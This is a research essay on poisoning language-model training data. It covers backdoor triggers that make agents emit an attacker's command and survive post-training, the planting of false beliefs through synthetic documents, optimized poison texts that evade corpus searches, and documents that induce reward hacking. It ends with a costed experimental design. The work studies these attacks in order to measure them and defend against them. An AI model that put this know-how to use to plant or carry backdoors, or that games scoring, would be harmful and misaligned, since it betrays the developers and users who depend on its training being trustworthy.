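The hits were concentrated on a minority of requests. In one of the 4-billion-parameter models, 3.96% of single replies to requests with the rare string contained the command. If every request had the same chance of a hit, sampling 32 replies to each would produce at least one hit on about 73% of requests. The actual figure was only 20.0%, so most requests were much less likely than average to produce the command.

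Repeated runs also differed widely. For the ordinary-looking trigger, the success rate at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across runs that differed only in random seed. At 4 billion parameters it ranged from 87.9% to 96.7%, so the increase with model size is clear for this trigger. But for the rare string, the ranges for neighbouring sizes overlap.

Models pretrained on clean text never produced the command. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of replies to requests without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on tests of general ability.

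The backdoor became more visible during post-training. In the 4-billion-parameter models, the ordinary-looking trigger had an average success rate of 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the chat format of the test requests, which a model first learns in fine-tuning. The pretraining figure is therefore a poor baseline, and the experiment cannot show how much of the association fine-tuning erased. Preference training and reinforcement learning removed little of it. The success rate for the rare string was 13.1% after fine-tuning, 13.8% after preference training and 10.5% after reinforcement learning.

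In the largest models, the ordinary-looking trigger worked almost nine times as often as the rare string, but part of this gap may come from the requests in which each trigger appeared. The ordinary-looking trigger appeared in requests to set up a system, where a command like the attacker's is a normal step. The rare string appeared with unrelated tasks, such as checking files, and the researchers had excluded tasks that might call for such a command anyway.

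### Stating an association or demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues planted the association in two ways. They trained some models on demonstrations, which were invented conversations where a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. They trained others on statements, which were ordinary prose presenting the connection between trigger and command as a fact. Demonstrations worked far worse, even though they look much more like the situation in which the agent will act. In the largest models, the ordinary-looking trigger succeeded on 3.2% of requests after training on demonstrations and on 92.7% after training on statements.

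For word meanings, the result supports same-goal transfer more than same-text transfer, because the 2020 sequences do not state anything.

The models also evidently learned what the triggers in the planted statements have in common, not just the individual strings. The ordinary-looking triggers in the main test were new examples of the same kind. After fine-tuning, the largest models produced the command for 92.0% of requests with new examples and 92.2% of requests with examples from the planted text.

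The attack is still a backdoor, but it is closer to same-goal transfer than an attack with a rare string, because users can activate it unknowingly. The trigger looks ordinary and its distinguishing element is a familiar word, but the whole trigger probably seldom appears in clean web text, so few clean uses offset the planted ones. If the attack changed the word's meaning, the change should also show when the word appears outside the trigger, but none of the reported controls tested that.

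#### Belief or response pattern

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations and statements teach the model different things. A demonstration teaches it to write the command after the trigger. Clean fine-tuning may overwrite this pattern because it contains many similar conversations with other replies. A statement teaches a supposed fact that the model can use later when choosing an action. Fine-tuning shows the model how to use its tools but includes nothing that contradicts the supposed fact, so the model retains it.

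The measurements support only part of this explanation. If fine-tuning had overwritten a demonstrated pattern, the success rate should have been high beforehand and low afterwards. In the largest models, with the ordinary-looking trigger, the rate was 0.0% after pretraining and 3.3% after fine-tuning. Perhaps the models learned the pattern only for the chat formats used in the planted conversations, none of which matched the test format. Testing the models in one of the planted formats before and after fine-tuning would show whether they had learned the pattern and, if so, whether they then lost it.

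Only the planted demonstrations used chat formats, and they came in 20 styles, while the statements came in 50. Chat formatting made little difference when Graf and colleagues planted product preferences, but their comparison concerned pretraining, not what remains after post-training. A fairer comparison would put statements into chat formats, retell demonstrations as prose, and use the same number of styles for both.

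Researchers could also test for the belief directly, since a model that believes in the connection should be able to describe it when asked and use it in reasoning about other matters. If the belief causes the behaviour, training the model on a plain correction should stop the behaviour, even if the correction includes no conversations. Hu and colleagues measured only how often the command appeared and how capable the models were, so belief remains a hypothesis about the cause.

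### Beliefs from synthetic documents

The hypothesis comes from work on synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one language model writes many varied documents that take a false claim for granted, and researchers then train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests of how deeply the second model believes the claim. They mostly used Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant that had already been post-trained. For each claim, they trained it on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Their 24 claims ranged from plausible recent events to violations of basic physics.

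One group of tests checked whether the model used the claim when the prompt didn't mention it. After training a model on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In the second group, they challenged the claim by telling the model it had just been fine-tuned on something false, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. For the third group, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use the model's internal vectors to separate true statements from false ones.

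The models generally used the planted claims in related tasks and defended them under pressure. They were less consistent about claims that contradict basic knowledge. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used it in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. When Slocum and colleagues stated the claims in the prompt instead of training on them, the model used them in tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between prompted models and models trained on 10,000 documents for each fact.

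In a stricter test on an 8-billion-parameter model, probes could tell most of the planted falsehoods from true statements. They failed on all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and on three of the five claims about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference may not mean disbelief, since the planted documents differ from normal text in other ways.

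These tests concerned facts, but the model may use a new meaning for an everyday word in some contexts and reject it in others, as it did with the new law of gravity.

It is also hard to plant a belief so that it changes only related beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to track changes in related beliefs and in control beliefs, which should have stayed the same. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the related beliefs changed in the expected direction, but the control beliefs changed too. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the control beliefs were more stable, but the related beliefs did not always change to match the planted claim.

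Most of this work trains a finished assistant on the documents and tests it immediately. It shows how deep a planted belief can go, while the agent experiment shows only that an association can survive post-training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come closer to combining the two in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about the assistant's intended character after pretraining but before alignment fine-tuning. Models that then received identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the documents. Here fine-tuning built on what the documents had taught, but the developers had chosen the documents and placed them late in training, which an attacker on the web cannot do.

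#### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about the assistant

Documents can also change what a model does by describing how models behave. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained a model on texts that discuss whether the assistant Claude exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The texts contained no examples of Claude doing so. Afterwards, the model exploited such flaws either more often or less often, depending on the texts.

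*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports an experiment that separates this effect from belief in a claim. The training documents said that the model Qwen3 believes something false. After training, the model acted as though it believed the falsehood only when its instructions called it Qwen3.

The poisoned agents may also have learned how an agent acts when it meets the trigger, without learning anything about the trigger itself, because the planted prose presents the rule as expected behaviour for a model. Running them under a different name or role would help show which they learned. An attacker who wants to change a word's meaning needs the new meaning to appear in every role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns more generally that researchers cannot assume a model believes a planted fact, because it may instead be role-playing or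 responding to context.

### Fixed output and small doses

The planted command is the same string every time, so the agent only has to reproduce it. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to the situation. Changing a word's meaning would require such behaviour, because the model would have to produce different output in every sentence.

The results at low doses are also too noisy to show how success depends on the amount of poison. In a single run with 50,000 planted documents, the 4-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 0.8% for the rare string, lower than its 1.4% with 2,500 documents. In another single run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 planted documents in a corpus of 40 billion tokens. In the main experiment, models of that size averaged 4.0% with ten times as much poison in 100 billion tokens.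 The smaller clean corpus may have helped the attack, but chance could easily account for much of the difference.

The command never appeared in five runs covering all three model sizes, each with 250 poisoned documents. The gibberish backdoor needed the same number of documents, but its documents were much longer.

Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. But their largest model has only 4 billion parameters, and its post-training was light. The fine-tuning set in *Alignment Pretraining* had about 15 times as many conversations as theirs. The agent experiment also lacked a stage that developers now often add between pretraining and post-training, in which they give high-quality data more weight.

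### Poison that does not contain the planted behaviour

A developer who suspects a particular association could search the corpus for texts that state or demonstrate it. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, planted a behaviour that such a search would miss. They wanted to let a dataset's owner detect whether someone has trained a model on it. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, each made of random tokens, and kept the pair out of the training text. They searched instead for other texts that would change a model's weights in nearly the same direction as the secret pair would.

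The team trained models from scratch on data in which these texts made up 0.003% of the tokens. The score was the share of the response's tokens that were among the model's 20 most likely predictions, which would be about 0.04% by chance. With five-token responses, the score was 20% for a model with 135 million parameters, 80% for one with 360 million and 100% for one with 1.4 billion. The 360-million-parameter model still averaged 59% when it split text into tokens differently from the model the team used to make the poison.

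Bouaziz and colleagues then trained the poisoned models on another billion tokens of clean text, and all three scores stayed the same. But this text was the same kind as the pretraining corpus, with no instructions or preference pairs. They leave other post-training methods to future work. The secret prompt, like other rare triggers, also has no ordinary uses.

One comparison in the study resembles the 2020 attack. It used random sequences, each containing one token from the prompt and one from the response, that together covered every such pair. The test involved four secrets with one-token responses. For the optimised texts, the probability that an unpoisoned model would do as well by chance was as low as 10⁻¹⁴, which corresponds to ranking all four response tokens among the model's top 20 predictions. For the paired tokens, it was 10⁻⁴ at best, about what a single correct first guess would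 give. The transformer therefore learned much less from co-occurrence in random sequences than from the optimised texts. This is only indirect evidence against same-text transfer, because the test measured recall of a response, not similarity between words.

The optimised texts are mostly nonsense, and Bouaziz and colleagues found that a quality classifier or a perplexity filter can remove them. In their present form, the texts would probably not pass the filters that developers apply to web text.

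## An experiment that would test the transfer directly

The most direct test of same-text transfer would add the 2020 word lists to a transformer's pretraining corpus and measure how the model then treats the attacked words. A single arXiv query in October 2026 found no study that did this, or that used other text with the same co-occurrence counts. The only related work it returned was *Spinning Language Models* (2021), which is about propaganda and cites the 2020 paper. The query could easily have missed a study that describes the experiment in other terms.

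A university group could afford to test the transfer directly. In the design below, the group trains GloVe and several transformers on the same text and uses the GloVe embeddings to confirm that the poison works.

### Corpora, words and doses

The researchers would start with a clean corpus of about 30 billion tokens and make three poisoned copies for use in the laboratory.

| Corpus | Planted text | Purpose |
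|---|---|---|
| Word lists | Sequences from the 2020 method, recomputed for this corpus | Tests same-text transfer |
| Matched sentences | Grammatical sentences with nearly the same co-occurrence counts | Tests whether word order is the obstacle |
| Statements | Varied prose that says what the attacked word means | Tests whether the model can learn the association at all |
| Clean | None | Baseline |

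If the attacked words don't move towards their targets in GloVe, the lists are faulty or too few for this corpus, and a failure in the transformers would not be evidence against transfer. The 300-dimensional version of GloVe suits this check best because it placed 87 of 100 attacked words among their targets' ten nearest neighbours in the 2020 benchmark, compared with 72 for the 100-dimensional version. Schuster and colleagues also found that neighbour ranks change between training runs, so each corpus needs several GloVe runs.

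The matched sentences should move the words in GloVe about as far as the lists do. They can't match the lists exactly, because grammatical sentences need words such as "the" and "of", which add other co-occurrences. Shuffling the words within each sentence would show whether these extra words matter. In a sentence of up to 11 words, every pair stays inside GloVe's ten-word window, so shuffling changes only the distance weights. The sentences shouldn't define the attacked word, but they may hint at its meaning, as the sentences about sautéed "ongchoi" do.

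Each poisoned corpus would contain planted sequences targeting the same 900 words: 300 invented, 300 rare and 300 common. A third of the words of each kind would get 125 sequences each, a third would get 1,250 (the dose in the 2020 benchmark) and a third would get 12,500. At 11 words per sequence, the planted text would total about 46 million words, or roughly 0.2% of the corpus.

The researchers would pair each attacked word at random with a target of the same part of speech, so that the word fits grammatically into sentences written for its target. Schuster and colleagues drew their pairs from the 100,000 most common words without this restriction. Random pairing also provides a control. If the planted text changes a word's meaning, the word should move towards its own target and not towards a decoy, which is another attacked word's target.

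A tokenizer would split the invented words into pieces, so the researchers could reserve a separate token for each word in half of the set. If the lists work only on that half, splitting is the obstacle.

The rare words would occur far less often in clean text than the common ones, so a fixed number of planted sequences would make up a larger share of the rare words' uses. This would show whether the count or the share matters for words in normal use, which the gibberish experiment did not test. When Schuster and colleagues hid company names, they set the number of added sequences as a share of the name's existing uses, never more than half.

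#### Is the dose high enough?

An amount of poisoned text that works in GloVe may be too small for a transformer to learn anything from it. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) planted four texts about invented entities in the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Every 1,000 training steps, an algorithm measured how well the model had learned the content and adjusted the number of planted paraphrases. By the end, the model had processed 26 million planted tokens, or 6.5 million per text, and answered 25% of the factual questions correctly.

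Other tests detect learning from much less text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted short biographies of fictional people into pretraining text. Sixteen copies were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to identify a missing detail almost every time when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. The model did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name.

The highest dose in this design is about 180,000 tokens per word. Bordt and Pawelczyk used about 0.003% of their corpus for each text, and the same share of this corpus would be 900,000 tokens. The statements corpus should therefore include a few extra words at that higher dose. If the model doesn't learn even those, it is too small or has had too little training for the experiment to show anything about the lists.

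#### When the model meets the poison

The position of the planted text in training also matters. When Wei and colleagues put all the insertions in the first quarter of training, the final model showed no memorisation of them. Putting them all in the last quarter produced more memorisation than spreading the same text evenly. Schuster and colleagues found a similar bias in word2vec. Their attack was much more effective when the planted sequences were at the end of the training file, although they shuffled the file for their reported experiments.

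The main runs should therefore scatter the poison at random. The researchers should also save the model at intervals, because transformers depend most on co-occurrence early in training. The lists might move a word at first and lose their effect later, and the researchers would miss this if they looked only at the final model.

### Measuring a change of meaning

The researchers would take four measurements on every model.

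**Examining neighbours in the input embedding table** applies the 2020 measurement to the lowest layer of a transformer. It works only for words that have their own token, and only in models with separate input and output tables. If a model uses one table for both, a change in that table could come from either role. The Hubble models keep the two separate.

**Neighbours of averaged contextual vectors.** The researchers would insert each candidate word into the same few hundred neutral sentences, record the model's vector for the word at several layers, and average the vectors over the sentences. Because every word appears in the same sentences, differences between the averages come from the words.

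Both neighbour measurements need the same list of candidates as GloVe, because a random word's chance of being in the top ten falls from 0.1% with 10,000 candidates to 0.0025% with 400,000. The list should leave out the rarest words, since Schuster and colleagues found that these sometimes appear as close neighbours of largely unrelated words.

**Probability in new sentences.** This measurement tests whether the model expects the attacked word where its target would fit. Let p₁ be the probability according to the poisoned model and p₀ the probability according to the clean one. For an attacked word w, let T be the beginning of a sentence that calls for its target and D one that calls for a decoy. The effect is

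[log p₁(w|T) − log p₀(w|T)] − [log p₁(w|D) − log p₀(w|D)]

If the planted text makes w three times as probable everywhere, only because w has become more frequent, both brackets equal log 3 and the effect is zero. If w becomes nine times as probable in the target's sentences and three times as probable in the decoy's, the effect is log 3, or about 1.1.

A GPT-style model may learn when to produce a word without learning what should follow it. The researchers should therefore also put the attacked word into the target's sentences and measure the probability of the words that follow it.

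**Answers to questions.** The model would choose a definition or category for the word from ten options and use the word in tasks that don't ask for its meaning. These questions must not resemble the planted text. Wei and colleagues planted answers to WinoGrande, a test of pronoun understanding, in one format, then asked the same questions in another. The models did worse on those questions than on ones they had never seen.

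The researchers should also test words spelled like the attacked ones. Souly and colleagues did a similar check for their language-switching backdoor, giving the model a string that only resembled the trigger.

The researchers would then give all models the same clean post-training and repeat the measurements. Hu and colleagues could not tell how much of their backdoor had been erased by fine-tuning, because their models had not learned the test's chat format beforehand. Measuring with ordinary sentences avoids this problem.

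### Which results would support which claim

The researchers should fix the rule for success before training. A reasonable rule is that a type of planted text works if, with every random seed, attacked words shift towards their own targets more than towards decoys, either in new sentences or in answers to questions. The neighbour measurements would help explain a result but should not decide it, since later layers can compensate for a shifted input vector, and a model's answers can change without the vector moving.

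If GloVe has confirmed that the lists work, the possible outcomes are:

| Word lists | Matched sentences | Statements | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Either | Either | Same-text transfer |
| Fail | Work | Either | Same-goal transfer only; the counts are enough if the text is grammatical |
| Fail | Fail | Work | Same-goal transfer only; the text has to state the association |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Neither, at these doses and model sizes |

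The answer may differ between kinds of words. For example, if the lists change invented words but not common ones, same-text transfer would occur only where there is no clean text to outweigh the poison.

If the model only learned to complete the planted lists word for word, that would be general exposure, because the planted text would have changed the model's behavior, but only on inputs that no user would type.

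An effect that disappears in post-training would still count as same-text transfer to the pretrained model. It would matter to developers who build on pretrained models, but not to people who use the finished assistant.

### How much 100 words can show

Schuster and colleagues planted the text for all 100 word pairs in one corpus and trained one embedding on it. The same approach makes the transformer experiment practical, because each training run tests 900 words.

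With 72 successes in 100, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/100), or about 0.045. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for proportions, gives a 95% interval of roughly 62% to 80%. For the 35 successes with skip-gram, the interval is 26% to 45%. A hundred words are therefore enough to distinguish a method that usually works from one that usually fails.

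They are less useful for ruling out a rare effect. If the lists fail on all 100 words in a group, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.6%. That might be enough for an attacker who could tell in advance which words are vulnerable.

These intervals assume that each word's result is independent of the others, but words in the same training run share a model, a random seed and an ordering of the data. If the results of n words in a run have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would be if they were independent. With 100 words and a correlation of only 0.05, this factor is 5.95, so the 100 words carry as much information as 17 independent ones, and the margin grows from 9 percentage points to about 21.

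More runs, each with a new seed and a new random pairing of words and targets, would address this problem. Comparisons within a run, such as targets against decoys, are less affected because both sides share the same model.

#### Interference between attacks

The planted text for one word could also affect the results for another. In GloVe this risk is fairly small. Schuster and colleagues report that their longer lists added at most a few occurrences of any word except the attacked one. The two-word sequences repeated the target more often, but in the résumé attacks they added at most 13% to its original count. Still, 900 attacks together could add many occurrences of a popular context word. The researchers should therefore check the totals, give every attack a different target, and avoid using any word as the target of one attack and the subject of another.

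Unlike GloVe, a transformer trained on millions of word lists may learn to recognise them as a separate kind of text and apply nothing from them elsewhere. A real attacker who wanted to change one word would plant far fewer lists, so the experiment could underestimate the attack. With the statements corpus, the experiment could overestimate the attack, because hundreds of invented definitions might teach the model to rely more on definitions. Each type of planted text therefore needs its own corpus.

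Two earlier projects found little interference between experiments, but those experiments had little in common. Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, personal information and benchmark questions into one model's training data, then trained three more models with one category each. Each of these three models behaved like the combined model on its own category.

Bordt and Pawelczyk devised a test for interference between experiments that researchers can run before pretraining. For each experiment, they take a partly trained model, continue training it briefly with about 1% of the data coming from that experiment, and measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They found no significant interference among the experiments they tested. When they applied the method to benchmarks, however, training on the answers to one set of science questions (ARC-Easy) raised accuracy on a harder set (ARC-Challenge)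 by 6.2 percentage points. They warn that experiments aimed at similar behaviours may affect one another, and 900 attacks on word meanings would be very similar.

A more direct check would be to retrain the smallest model with only a tenth of the attacked words. If those words shift as much as before, interference is probably not a serious problem.

### Existing tools and their cost

Much of what the experiment needs is already public.

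| Source | Model sizes | Training text | What the experiment could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 1 and 8 billion parameters | 100 or 500 billion tokens | Paired clean and altered models; software for editing a tokenised corpus |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | 179 million to 2.7 billion | 210 billion tokens | Training code, saved models and the interference test |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | Code for pretraining and three stages of post-training |

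The Hubble models would let researchers test some of the measurements before training anything. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each biography to appear between 0 and 256 times, so researchers can check whether a fictional person's name moves closer to words for that person's occupation as the number of copies rises. This would show whether the measurements can detect a planted association, though it wouldn't test the word lists.

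Bordt and Pawelczyk show that a single training run can include many experiments without damaging the model. They ran ten at once, changing 1.8% of the training tokens. The model's loss on held-out text was 2.6100, compared with 2.6088 for a model trained without the experiments. Five of the ten reproduced earlier findings, including the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors that Zhang and colleagues had inserted during pretraining.

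Training their 1.5-billion-parameter model took 15 days on eight Nvidia H100 processors, or 2,880 GPU-hours. If training time is proportional to model size times training tokens, the same model would take about 410 GPU-hours on 30 billion tokens, and models with 546 million and 179 million parameters would take about 150 and 50 GPU-hours. Training all three sizes on four corpora with three seeds each makes 36 runs and about 7,300 GPU-hours, or 38 days on the same eight processors. Renting them at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour would cost about $22,000. Post-training and failed runs would add to this, and small models usually use the hardware less efficiently.

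By the same arithmetic, a pilot that trains the smallest model on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia would take only two or three GPU-hours. It would also repeat the 2020 attack on the kind of corpus for which Schuster and colleagues designed it.

Resuming the training of an existing model would also save money. Souly and colleagues did this with Pythia, whose developers published saved models along with the internal state of the training algorithm, so others can continue the original training exactly. Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for similar experiments on OLMo models. But a resumed model has already learned the common words and passed the early stage when word lists are most likely to work. A failure there would be weaker evidence against same-text transfer than a failure in a model trained from scratch.

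### What small models would leave open

The largest model in this plan has 1.5 billion parameters, and the results might not hold for much bigger ones. Larger models tend to learn more from the same planted text. In the Hubble experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised inserted text after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model did. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the effects of their experiments generally grew with model size, and that training on planted mathematics problems improved reasoning only in models with at least 546 million parameters. A failure in small models would therefore not rule out success in large ones. But a large model may be better at telling word lists from prose, which would reduce the lists' effect. The three model sizes span only a factor of eight, so a trend across them would be limited evidence about the largest models.

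It is also unknown how corpus size would affect a planted word meaning. Wei and colleagues inserted the same text into corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens, and models of the same size memorised it less well in the larger corpus. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of documents needed for a backdoor hardly depended on corpus size. The answer matters a great deal for current systems, because Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 500 times the corpus proposed here. Repeating the smallest runs with the same poison in a corpus five times as large would take relatively little compute and would test which pattern word meanings follow.

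The experiment would also skip the filtering that web text goes through before it enters a training corpus, and its post-training would be much lighter than a commercial developer's. If the lists worked, the experiment would show that a transformer can learn from them, but not that an attacker could get them into a commercial model.

Adding an 8-billion-parameter model would narrow the gap in size, but each run would take about 11,700 GPU-hours, more than the 36 smaller runs combined. This assumes training on 160 billion tokens, the usual 20 per parameter.
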